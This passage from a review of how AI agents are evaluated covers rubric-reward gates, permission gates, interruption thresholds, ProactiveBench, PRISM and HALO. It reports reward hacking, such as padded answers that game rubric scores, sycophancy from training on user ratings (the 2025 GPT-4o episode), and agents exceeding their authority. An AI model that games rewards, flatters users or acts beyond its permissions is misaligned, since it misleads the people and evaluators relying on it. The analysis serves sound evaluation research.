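With the weighted sum, the model learned to write answers four times as long. In one of them, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The researchers also edited answers from the untrained model to measure how each edit changed the rewards. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With all-or-nothing groups, naming an item without discussing it lowered the reward by 0.3. A version trained to write answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the damage.

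Scoring criteria as an all-or-nothing group changes how much the model gains from meeting one more of them. Suppose three criteria are worth one point each. If the points are simply added, meeting the third criterion always earns one point. In an all-or-nothing group, it earns three points if the answer also meets the other two, and nothing otherwise. If the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the others, meeting the third earns 0.75 points on average. At 90%, it earns 2.43. The group therefore rewards completing a nearly complete set more than meeting isolated criteria.

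The all-or-nothing groups recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, but every version in the table remained far below the untrained model. Partial credit did about as well as strict credit. The experiment is good evidence against adding up separate criteria, but it does not show that strict gates are the best replacement. An LLM judge, rather than doctors, did the scoring. On science questions, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little.

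Two other experiments compared a full gate with a weaker version and with none:

| | Full gate | Weaker version | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 45.65% | 41.30% | 39.13% |
| Instruction following, score | 58.1 | 55.7 | 53.6 |

The mathematics results come from *H²R* (2026), in which a model earned credit for its intermediate steps only if its final answer was correct. Without this gate, 34.2% of wrong answers still scored well for their steps. All three accuracy figures are multiples of 1/46, so the test may have contained only 46 problems. If so, the full gate led to just three more correct answers than no gate. The other results come from *AdvancedIF* (2025), which compared a reward for meeting every criterion, a reward for the share met, and an average of the two. Its benchmark also emphasizes meeting every criterion, which favors the model trained with the first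 reward.

*OpenReward* (2025) describes a model trained to judge long answers by searching for evidence. The researchers rewarded its searches only if its final judgement was correct. When they removed that condition, the model searched too much, which resembles busywork. When they rewarded only the final judgement, it searched too little.

Gates can also leave a model with too little to learn from. If it has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of five criteria, it meets all five in only one of 32 attempts on average. In a training method that compares eight attempts at a time, all eight would then score zero 78% of the time. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a model learned less from an all-or-nothing reward for the final result than from a reward that added up criteria. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that strict thresholds did worse than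 a gradual version when rewards varied continuously. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports that a smooth gate on correctness stopped reward hacking, but warns that gating too aggressively on very hard tasks prevents the model from starting to learn.

This difficulty matters less when an evaluator only selects proposals, because the agent does not have to learn from the gate. A team can therefore use a stricter gate for selection than for training.

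### Permission and reversibility

Permission works as a gate because a large benefit does not entitle an agent to act without it. The gate should come before the action rather than before the proposal. An agent that may not write to a client can still suggest a letter, and if the gate blocked the suggestion, the user could not approve it. Thoughtbox's job posts its proposals and waits for a person to add a label before it implements one. According to Thoughtbox's *AgentOps Day-0 Bootstrap*, one kind of label starts a rehearsal that changes no code, and another starts the implementation.

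GitHub (2026) offers a different gate for agents that label, assign and close issues. The agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. High-confidence changes take effect automatically, while the others wait for a person to review them. This saves reviewing time, but it relies on the agent's own rating, and agents are often overconfident. The rating also doesn't measure how easily a change can be reversed. A person can correct a wrong label in seconds, but if an agent wrongly closes a customer's report, everyone may forget about it.

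Microsoft recommends human approval for changes that are hard to reverse, though it has not measured how much this helps. People should decide in advance which changes are hard to reverse, as they should with the stakes of an action. They should also test the means of reversal, because a written plan to restore a database is useless without a working backup.

### Cheap checks first

When a proposal must meet every condition, the order of the checks affects how long they take but not which proposals pass, provided each check gives the same result whenever it runs. Suppose a program checks links in one second and rejects 20% of proposals, while a person takes five minutes to judge usefulness and rejects 70%. With 100 proposals, checking links first reduces the person's work from 500 minutes to 400. If the checks fail independently, it is fastest to start with the one that takes the least time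 per rejection.

*FinProBench* (2026) uses this order to validate rubrics for financial work, starting with automated checks, then reviewing whether the rubric can distinguish better work from worse, and finally testing whether two evaluators agree. Checks in code can also be harder to fool. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracted values from answers and a program compared them with the correct ones. This wrongly gave credit on 18.0% of tests with deliberately deceptive answers, compared with 21.2% when a language model judged the answers without the program. The full method also gates essential criteria, but it changes several things at once, so its overall improvement does not show how much the gate contributed.

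A usefulness check can sometimes be easy enough to run early. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, first checks automatically whether a change needs documentation. The result matched the maintainers' view in 41 of 42 cases. The question is narrow and the sample is small, but this suggests that a program can screen out some unnecessary work before anyone assesses its quality.

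### False rejections and the pull of the line

Each extra gate adds a chance of rejecting good work by mistake. In *MKA* (2026), an automatic rater failed 2.1% of the criteria that people had passed. If errors at different gates were independent, five gates with that error rate would reject 10% of sound proposals, and ten would reject 19%. The same rater passed 7.1% of the criteria that people had failed. At that rate, a chore that should fail only the leverage gate would still pass it 7.1% of the time, however many documentation gates the team added.

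Other judges are much less reliable. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on only 78.5% of verdicts about research answers. If they disagreed at that rate on each of the five gates, independently, they would agree on all five for only 30% of proposals, so whether a proposal passed could depend heavily on which model judged it.

Making a gate stricter can also suppress good work. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) used a gradual gate that reduced the reward for suspicious answers. At the best setting, high-scoring genuine answers kept 78% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. Stricter settings reduced reward hacking further but suppressed genuine answers too much.

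A fixed threshold also encourages proposals that barely meet it. If the leverage gate is set at 3, the agent gains a lot by describing a chore well enough to move its score from 2 to 3, but the gate gives no extra credit for finding work that deserves a 5. The team should therefore still give proposals credit for leverage above the minimum when scoring them.

Letting agents resubmit rejected proposals makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent proposes 90 chores and 10 important repairs, and the gate passes 10% of the chores and 90% of the repairs. Nine of each get through. If the agent can reword and resubmit each rejected proposal twice, and the judge's errors are independent each time, about 24 chores and all 10 repairs get through. The share of repairs falls from half to 29%. Thoughtbox's evaluator returns two to four edits that would raise each proposal's score. These edits could help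 a good idea with a weak test plan pass, but they could also help a cosmetic proposal pass. A team can limit resubmissions and require new evidence or a real change to the plan each time.

A team can find some false rejections by having a person review a random sample of rejected proposals without knowing which gate they failed.

### An exception for work that is hard to prove

The repair in the first example scores 5 for leverage but only 2 for its test plan. A team that requires at least 3 for test plans can still consider the repair through an exception path, in which a person reviews a few proposals that failed a gate on proof. Thoughtbox has something similar for finished work. Its report template includes the verdict ["NEEDS HUMAN DECISION"](Thoughtbox), along with a list of the decisions required.

 

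The agent's request should name the gate that the proposal failed, explain why the proof is hard to get, and suggest a first step that could produce it. For the repair, the first step might be to spend two hours reproducing the fault, which could also supply the missing test. The exception should never waive a permission gate.

Without a limit, an agent could label every weak proposal an exception. If the team accepts only one exception request a week, the agent has to choose its best candidate. Suppose each review takes 15 minutes and only one in ten leads to a repair like the earlier one, with an expected net benefit of 23 hours. Ten reviews would take two and a half hours, so allowing exceptions would be well worth it even though most requests wouldn't lead to a repair.

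A language model might eventually help choose which requests a person sees. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses a benchmark of 92 comparisons to test whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, and agreement with experts would not prove that the preferred research turned out more useful.

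The team should record what happens to the proposals it lets through as exceptions. If most of them turn out well, the gate is probably rejecting other good work too, and the team should relax it.

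## Interruptions, and when the agent should stay silent

A proposal that passes every gate still interrupts the person who has to read it. Its *interruption cost* is the time and concentration the user loses when it appears, beyond the minutes spent reviewing it, and depends on what the user is doing. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a study in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption during a bug fix and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. They caution that such findings may not apply to messages a developer can leave until later.

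### How useful proposals add up to a loss

Suppose a developer uses several agents that together send 20 proposals a day. Every proposal is correct, takes 3 minutes to review and saves 8 minutes, so an evaluator who scores them one at a time records a gain of 5 minutes for each. If each proposal also interrupts the developer, who loses 10 minutes of concentration, the developer ends the day 100 minutes behind. If the same proposals arrived in two batches, with one interruption per batch, the developer would end the day 80 minutes ahead. An evaluator could not detect this difference by reading the proposals, because their wording is the same in both cases.

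Batching works only for proposals that can wait, and somebody has to look at all the agents together. The team behind an agent that sends two proposals a day may consider it quiet, without knowing about the other 18.

An evaluator who samples only the proposals that users saw has a further problem. Suppose three agents watch the same 100 moments of a developer's work, and the developer would welcome help at 20 of them:

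| | Talkative | Selective | Nearly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome proposals | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Unwelcome proposals | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Missed opportunities | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Moments when silence was right | 40 | 74 | 80 |
| Share of shown proposals that were welcome | 33% | 75% | 100% |

The sample contains only the proposals in the first two rows. The nearly silent agent ranks first by the share of its proposals that users welcomed, and the talkative agent ranks first by the number welcomed. The selective agent ranks first on neither measure, although it is the best of the three if a missed opportunity is between about 0.4 and 17 times as bad as an unwelcome proposal. It is the best because it stays silent at 74 moments when a proposal would have been a nuisance, and the sample includes none of those moments.

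A rising acceptance rate is ambiguous in the same way. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month study in which a tool used developers' feedback to time its code suggestions, and acceptance rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. If the tool showed less than about 26% as many suggestions as before, developers accepted fewer in total, and we can't tell from the two rates whether that happened.

### Horvitz's threshold

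In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz treated the choice of whether to interrupt as a calculation. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

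For the choice between acting and not acting, there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility (a number for how good it is for the user):

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | *u*(*A*, *G*) | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) |
| Agent does not act | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of each choice is

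acting: *p* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

not acting: *p* · *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

Horvitz plots these as two straight lines that cross at a probability he calls *p*\*. Setting them equal gives

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

*H* is the harm of acting when the user does not want help, *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*). *B* is the benefit of acting when the user wants help, *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*). If both are positive, the agent should act when *p* is above *p*\* and stay silent when *p* is below it.

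Suppose that when the user wants help, acting is worth 1 and staying silent is worth 0.4. When the user doesn't want help, acting is worth 0.6 and staying silent is worth 0.9. Then *B* is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and *H* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent should act if it is more than 33% sure that the user wants help. If the user is concentrating and an unwanted action is worth only 0.3, the threshold rises to 50%. An agent that is 40% sure should therefore act in the first case but stay silent in the second.

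The threshold is also higher when users can easily call on the agent themselves, so such an agent should volunteer less often. LookOut's users, for example, could start it by clicking an icon. If such an icon raises the utility of not acting when the user does need help from 0.4 to 0.8, *B* falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 60%.

Good design can also lower the threshold by making wrong guesses less disruptive. If the user didn't answer LookOut's question, it apologised and disappeared. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the relevant week and let the user choose.

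The rule works well only if the agent's probability estimate is accurate. Horvitz first trained LookOut's classifier on about 500 messages that concerned the calendar and 500 that did not. If only a tenth of a user's email concerns meetings, evidence that justifies a 50% estimate in that balanced set justifies only 10% in the user's mailbox. An agent that did not correct for this difference would interrupt far too often, even if it followed the rule exactly.

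### PRISM's two probabilities

Wanting help and accepting a particular offer are different things. A developer may need help with a failing test but refuse it during a meeting. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate two probabilities: *p*_need, that the user needs help, and *p*_accept, that the user would accept the offer. Their agent intervenes when

*p*_accept ≥ *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *p*_need · *C*_FN)

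The rule comes from comparing two expected costs, where *C*_FA is the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN is the cost of missed help. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*_accept) · *C*_FA, because only a refused offer counts as a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p*_accept · *p*_need · *C*_FN, because it does harm only if the user needed help and would have accepted it. The agent chooses the option with the lower expected cost, and rearranging the comparison gives the formula.

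With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 3 for missed help, the threshold is 0.40 when *p*_need is 0.5 and about 0.77 when it is 0.1. The agent would make an offer with a 60% chance of acceptance in the first case but not in the second. If the need is certain, the threshold falls to 0.25, the same as Horvitz's with *H* = 1 and *B* = 3.

The formula multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent, but people are probably more likely to accept help they need. It also does not penalize offers that users accept but do not need, so it has the same weaknesses as using acceptance as the target.

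An appendix to the paper gives a different threshold, *p*_need · *C*_FN / (*C*_FA + *p*_need · *C*_FN), which rises with *p*_need, and states that all reported results use this version. With the same costs, the threshold would be 0.60 when *p*_need is 0.5 and only 0.23 when it is 0.1, so the agent would speak up more readily when the user was less likely to need help. The statement appears in the description of one summary measure and may apply only to that measure, but we still can't be sure that PRISM's results test the rule it derives.

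### ProactiveBench

Those results come from ProactiveBench, which Lu, Yang and colleagues built for *Proactive Agent* (2025) to test whether an agent offers help at the right moments. They recorded what people did on their computers, including typing, mouse movements and web pages visited, and used a language model to turn the records into short descriptions of events. A typical description is "The user opens a new browser tab and navigates to the Google." After each event, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent. The test set has 233 real events, and the training set has 6,790 events from simulated coding, writing and daily life.

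To learn which proposals people would want, the researchers had nine language models propose tasks and kept five proposals for each event. Three annotators marked each proposal "accept" or "reject", or chose "reject all" if they thought the events called for no help, and the majority vote set the label. The researchers used 1,640 of the resulting 1,760 labelled entries to train a reward model that predicts whether a person would accept a proposal or agree with the agent's silence.

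On the other 120 entries, the reward model matched the annotators' majority 91.7% of the time. GPT-4o, without that training, did so only 50.8% of the time because it accepted nearly any offer of help. The reward model did worst on missed needs, matching the annotators in 80% of the cases where they thought the agent should have spoken. GPT-4o matched them in 3% of those cases.

ProactiveBench has three main measures:

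- *Recall* is accepted proposals divided by accepted proposals plus missed needs.
- *Precision* is accepted proposals divided by all proposals shown.
- *F*₁ combines the two, as in the Context Grounding Score.

In the earlier example, *F*₁ ranks the selective agent first (0.82), the talkative one second (0.50) and the nearly silent one last (0.18), which is a sensible order. It doesn't need to count correct silences to do this, because missed needs lower recall and unwelcome proposals lower precision. The benchmark's "false-alarm" rate is the share of shown proposals that users rejected. It does not measure how often the agent spoke when it should have been silent, which would require counting the quiet moments.

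### From constant offers to better timing

The table compares some of Lu and colleagues' results with those of Fu and colleagues, who replaced the reward model with a majority vote of three language models:

| | Judge | Recall | Precision | *F*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Reward model | 100% | 35% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reward model | 98% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Reward model | 98% | 48% | 65% |
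| Qwen2-7B, trained on ProactiveBench | Reward model | 100% | 50% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Three models | 98% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | Three models | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | Three models | 99% | 77% | 87% |

The first four models rarely missed a need because they almost always offered something, but users would have rejected at least half of their offers. In one case, GPT-4o-mini offered a guide to getting started with a code editor when the user had only double-clicked its icon. These models are now outdated, so their figures are weak evidence about current agents, but they do show that an agent can reach near-perfect recall by offering help all the time.

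Fu and colleagues report that PRISM raises *F*₁ by 20 points over the trained Qwen2-7B. However, their figures for the older models are identical to Lu and colleagues', even though the judge had changed, so part of the gain may come from the change of judge. DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model that served as PRISM's teacher, is a fairer comparison. PRISM beat it by 4.7 points in precision and 3.3 in *F*₁. When people did the judging, PRISM still led by 2.8 points in *F*₁, though they would have rejected about a quarter of its offers.

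PRISM's largest gain over the untrained Qwen3-8B was in recall, which rose from 74% to 99%, while precision rose by only four points. PRISM's timing improved mostly because it spoke up in cases where the untrained model had stayed silent.

Fu and colleagues also tested threshold rules on the untrained model, whose probability estimates were poor. A fixed bar of 0.5 achieved an *F*₁ of 81%, one that moved with *p*_need 70%, and one set from the costs alone 47%. If the true probability of need is 0.5 but the agent estimates 0.1, with the same costs of 1 and 3, the bar rises from 0.40 to 0.77, and the agent withholds an offer with a 60% chance of acceptance. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.9, against 0.4 for speaking. A simple rule can therefore do better than an optimal one until the agent's probabilities are reliable.

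Reasoning carefully about every event would also be slow and expensive. PRISM reasons at length only when its first estimate of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened for about 11% of events. This gave an *F*₁ of 88%, compared with 83% for quick answers alone and 87% for long reasoning on every event. The slowest 5% of responses took at least 196 milliseconds, compared with 312 milliseconds for long reasoning on every event.

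*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, including Horvitz, 2026) measures timing more directly than earlier work. The researchers used recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as binding a notebook, with instructions from a headset assistant that waited to be asked for the next step. They tested whether current models could tell when a step was complete, so that an assistant could move on unprompted.

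Andrist and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here, because one mistake among hundreds of video frames hardly changes the average but can ruin the interaction. For example, a program that checks once a second during a one-minute step, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, has a 45% chance of announcing the next step too early. They therefore measure how much of the possible waiting time the assistant saves, and penalise every premature intervention. No model or prompting method was clearly best. They conclude that the models must improve a lot before it makes sense to test such an assistant with users.

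### Scoring each decision, including silence

Bui and Evangelopoulos propose a score that covers silent decisions as well as spoken ones. *Insight Decision Quality* (IDQ) is

IDQ(π) = (1/*T*) Σ *S*(*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ\*, *s*ₜ)

*T* is the number of decision points, *a*ₜ is what the agent did at point *t*, *a*ₜ\* is the action annotators judged best, and *s*ₜ is the state of the developer and the project. *S* is 1 for the best action, between 0 and 1 for a reasonable alternative, and at or near 0 for a needless interruption or a missed opportunity.

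*Learning Lift* (LL) measures whether the agent improves after feedback. It compares a version that may learn from earlier responses with a frozen version that may not, at the same later decision points:

LL = IDQ(π_adapted) − IDQ(π_frozen)

Suppose a developer has dismissed several minor alerts while concentrating. The next five decisions might go as follows, with invented scores:

| Situation | Best action | Frozen agent | Adapted agent |
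|---|---|---|---|
| Minor alert, developer concentrating | Stay silent | Notify (0) | Stay silent (1) |
| Urgent migration, developer concentrating | Notify | Notify (1) | Notify (1) |
| Unclear request in a ticket | Ask | Draft (0.5) | Draft (0.5) |
| Minor alert, developer between tasks | Notify | Notify (1) | Stay silent (0) |
| Another minor alert, developer concentrating | Stay silent | Notify (0) | Stay silent (1) |

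The frozen agent's IDQ is 0.5 and the adapted agent's is 0.7, so the Learning Lift is 0.2. The adapted agent has learned something useful, but it has overgeneralized and now withholds minor alerts even when the developer is free. The average doesn't show this, so an evaluator should look at which decisions changed.

As with the Context Grounding Score, Bui and Evangelopoulos report no results for either measure, and annotators may not agree on the best action. Every decision also has the same weight, so missing an urgent security problem can count no more than sending one pointless alert. There is also little to score in current products. Bui and Evangelopoulos reviewed public documentation for five deployed coding agents and found none that clearly computed an interruption cost or treated silence as a deliberate choice.

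### Giving agents an interruption budget

A developer can limit how many times an agent may interrupt, instead of assigning a penalty to each interruption. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* with eight language models that handled requests in retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. Simulated users started with a vague goal and gave details only when asked. An *interruption budget* capped the number of optional questions at one, two or three. Questions that company policy required, such as those to check a customer's identity, did not count.

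Ten quick, necessary questions may bother someone less than five pointless ones, so the researchers also measured *user-attention cost*. Each question costs

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

where *r* is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. An LLM judge supplies both ratings. A clear question with *r* = 16 costs 1.3 units if the agent really needs the answer (*v* = 9) and 2.0 if it could have looked the answer up (*v* = 2). Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions, and 75% of the time they found the one with the higher cost more tiring, leaving out ties.

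| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward, out of 100 | Share of asking's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Without a limit, the agents averaged 49.4 points. With the budgets, they kept 86% to 94% of that total, but they earned most of those points without asking anything. The last column gives the share of the additional points from asking that they kept under each budget. Agents limited to one question lost about half of these additional points.

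Whether a three-question limit is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of attention used, roughly half the average for all questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit should prefer the limit. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention used by only 16%.

Comparing how much agents gain for the same amount of attention reveals differences that a count of questions would hide. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3 to 7.8 points per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Setting the same limit on questions for every agent would therefore be a mistake. The models that ask well gained enough from a second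 or third question to justify it, and most of the others did best with one.

Zhang and colleagues then had agents review each question before asking it, using a record of what the user had already said. At the same budget, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%. The review removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated least valuable and 5% of those it rated most valuable. Agents that reviewed their questions without the record removed good and bad ones alike, and they achieved less for the same demand on the user's attention than agents that did no review.

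The study covers questions agents ask during assigned tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about unsolicited proposals. Its users were simulated, and the results depended on how readily they volunteered information. Budgets worked less well for a research task in which the user held between 2 and 20 clues, where they reduced the demand on the user's attention by 16% but lost 3.1 points. A fixed daily limit on proposals could fail similarly, by letting the agent waste the user's attention on a quiet day and blocking an important proposal on a busy one.

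### Agents that say almost nothing

An agent can avoid every unwelcome proposal by making none. If the score counted only unwelcome proposals, the nearly silent agent in the first table would have a perfect score, and so would a program that did nothing. That program's accuracy, the share of moments at which it made the right choice, would be 80%, because silence was right at 80 of the 100 moments. If help were needed at only 5% of moments, its accuracy would be 95%. IDQ has the same weakness when annotators label every moment, so its score depends on how many quiet moments they include.

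Lu and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they let models revise their proposals after feedback from the reward model. GPT-4o's recall fell from 98% to 57%, while its precision rose only from 48% to 55%. Its *F*₁ dropped from 65% to 56%, but its accuracy rose from 50% to 58%, so the change would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only accuracy. Fu and colleagues caused a more extreme shift by deliberately making PRISM's settings very pessimistic. Precision reached 89%, but recall fell to 37%.

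A reward can discourage both faults without labelling any silent moment. Suppose an agent earns 3 points for an accepted proposal, loses 1 for a rejected one and gets 0 for silence. Speaking then pays if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Silence costs nothing directly, but an agent that stays silent when the user would have accepted gives up 3 points:

| | Talkative | Selective | Nearly silent |
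|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 20 | 48 | 6 |
| Reward per proposal shown | 0.33 | 2 | 3 |

The selective agent has the highest total. Subtracting 1 point for each false alarm and 3 for each missed opportunity would rank the agents the same way, because all three had the same 20 opportunities. Dividing each total by the number of proposals shown would put the nearly silent agent first, so the evaluator should instead add up the reward over all the moments the agent watched. The size of the penalty also matters. If the agent lost 10 points for each rejection, speaking would be worthwhile only above a 77% chance of acceptance, and the selective agent's total would be −6, worse than if it had stayed silent throughout.

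An agent trained on such a reward can't learn whether users would have accepted a proposal it never showed them. Early rejections can therefore permanently stop it from offering some kinds of help, unless it occasionally shows a borderline proposal when a mistake would do little harm.

The way a team defines a rejection can also lead an agent to stay silent about the wrong things. The team might count any warning that nobody acts on as a false alarm, even if the warning is true. This is a reasonable way to measure noise, since a correct warning about something unimportant still wastes time. But developers can fix a typo the same day, while a warning about a failing design may wait a month until someone has time for it. If the team counts after a week, it will record the design warning as a false alarm, and the agent will learn to report typos instead of design problems.

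To count missed opportunities directly, an evaluator needs a list of moments when the agent could have helped that doesn't depend on what the agent said. If the system logs proposals the agent considered but withheld, the evaluator can start with those, but they leave out needs the agent never noticed. Users' own requests can reveal some of these needs. For example, if a developer asks for help with a failing release at four o'clock and the relevant error appeared at two, the agent may have missed a chance to help.

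Reviewers can also check a random sample of silent moments, using only what the agent could have known then. Suppose they check 100 of 1,000 silent moments and find three missed opportunities. Their best estimate for all 1,000 is 30, but the true number could easily be from about 6 to 85. An LLM judge could check more moments, but GPT-4o had only 3% agreement on missed needs, so the evaluator should first test the judge on known misses.

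In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, simulated users each held back an average of 7.1 requirements, such as a price limit. Even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of these requirements. A score based only on the questions the agents asked would not have shown this problem, which was larger than the problem of unnecessary questions.

A random sample of the agent's silent moments will rarely include the most serious misses. If the agent should have warned of a serious security fault in one of 1,000 silent moments, reviewers who check 100 at random have a 10% chance of finding it. They should also look through incidents that did real damage and ask whether the agent had enough evidence to warn someone. Fu and colleagues recommend fixed safety rules for such cases, so that an agent cannot withhold a critical security warning because it calculates that interrupting would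 be too disruptive.

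## User approval compared with benefit to the user

Agents that learn when to speak usually learn from how people respond to them. ProactiveBench's labels, for example, record whether annotators would accept a proposal. Acceptance is easy to record, and a user who keeps rejecting an agent's proposals is probably getting little from it, but people also accept proposals that do them no good.

### Four signals from the user

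A user can accept a proposal without saying that it was good, say that it was good without using the result, and use the result without ending up better off.

Suppose an agent offers four managers a weekly summary of what their competitors are doing. The first accepts because that is quicker than considering the offer, then complains when the summary arrives. The second gives the first issue a thumbs-up but never opens another. The third uses it every Monday in place of a ten-minute chat with a colleague who knew more, and her decisions are no better than before. Only the fourth, who spots a price change in time to respond, is better off.

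A user can also benefit without giving any of the first three signals. If an agent has standing permission to renew a website's security certificate and does so, the site stays up and nobody notices.

| Signal | When it usually arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the proposal | Seconds or minutes | Whether the user looked at it closely |
| Says it was good | Minutes or days | Faults the user can't see, and users who say nothing |
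| Uses the result | Days or weeks | Whether something else would have done as well |
| Is better off | Weeks or months | Little, but measuring it requires a comparison with silence |

### How training for approval goes wrong

Suppose an agent can make one of three proposals to a developer, with invented figures:

| Proposal | Chance of acceptance | Time gained if accepted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
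| Correct a typo in a comment | 95% | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Rewrite a working module in the developer's favourite style | 80% | −60 minutes | −48 minutes |
| Test whether the backups can be restored | 40% | 300 minutes | 120 minutes |

Ranking the proposals by acceptance puts the most valuable one, the backup test, last. The developer accepts the typo correction because there is nothing to object to. She accepts the rewrite because it suits her taste, and she may praise it because she sees the tidier code but not the hour she will lose to new bugs. The backup test is valuable because it slightly reduces the chance of losing weeks of data, so even a developer who accepts it may never see it help.

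More persuasive wording makes this worse. If the agent learns to describe the rewrite so well that 96% of developers accept it, the rewrite moves to the top of the ranking and its average loss grows to 58 minutes. Tang and colleagues add that an agent can get a high acceptance rate by choosing users who are easy to please, or by making acceptance the default.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The following week, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some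 expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

The trial with users was not an independent check on the reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI's explanation is well informed, but the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode also involved only answers to users' questions, and an agent that chooses its own proposals has even more ways to please users.

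User feedback can still improve an agent if the reward also depends on the results of its work. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the code responsible for vaguely described bugs, using language models to simulate users. They rewarded the agent for finding the right code, added a small bonus if all its questions were easy to answer, and penalized questions that wasted the user's effort. They also raised or lowered the reward depending on whether the agent followed the user's preferences, such as asking all its questions at the start.

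| | Finding the right code | Sessions needing little user effort | Sessions following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on results only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on results and user feedback | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

All scores are out of 100. Adding feedback barely lowered the agent's results, while training on results alone made it worse at following preferences.

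Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix problems with three agents. The trained agent's average overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. But participants resolved 71% of problems with the trained agent, 70% with the untrained one and 85% with GPT-5. Training had made the agent more pleasant to work with, which has some value of its own, but hardly any better at solving problems. Someone choosing by rating would see little difference between the trained agent and GPT-5, despite the 14-point gap in problems resolved. That gap is more than twice its standard error if each agent had about 100 sessions, as the study's design implies.

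### Human verdicts in HALO

An evaluator can ask other people to judge a proposal, which removes the user's wish to hear good news. Pei and colleagues did this in HALO, using 400 scenarios in the lives of 50 fictional people. The scenarios cover four kinds of need:

- A *dependency* is something missing that a future activity requires.
- A *blockage* stops an activity that has already begun.
- A *risk* is a possible harm that has not yet happened.
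- An *opportunity* is an optional benefit.

Each scenario unfolds over four to six events in apps such as email, calendar and chat. At a given moment, the agent sees the events so far and can search a database and text files any number of times before taking one action or none. The designers hid at least one decisive fact in the database or files. For example, the calendar may show an upcoming trip, while the database shows which supplies are missing and a file lists who may approve purchases. Those facts could justify a reminder without permitting the agent to buy anything.

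Annotators decided whether each response was useful, well supported, timely and within the agent's authority. They accepted silence when there was good reason to wait. When they rejected an action, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. In 61.2% of rejections, the agent had acted too early or done too much.

In one scenario, a stored instruction allowed the agent to send a relative only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked the message as excessive. A user who cared only about convenience might have preferred the longer message.

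Counting accepted actions would have misranked some models. Pei and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 623 moments that both faced. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted more often, and its share of moments with an acceptable action was 5.9 percentage points higher. But its share of moments with correct silence was 20.7 points lower, so its overall score was 14.8 points lower.

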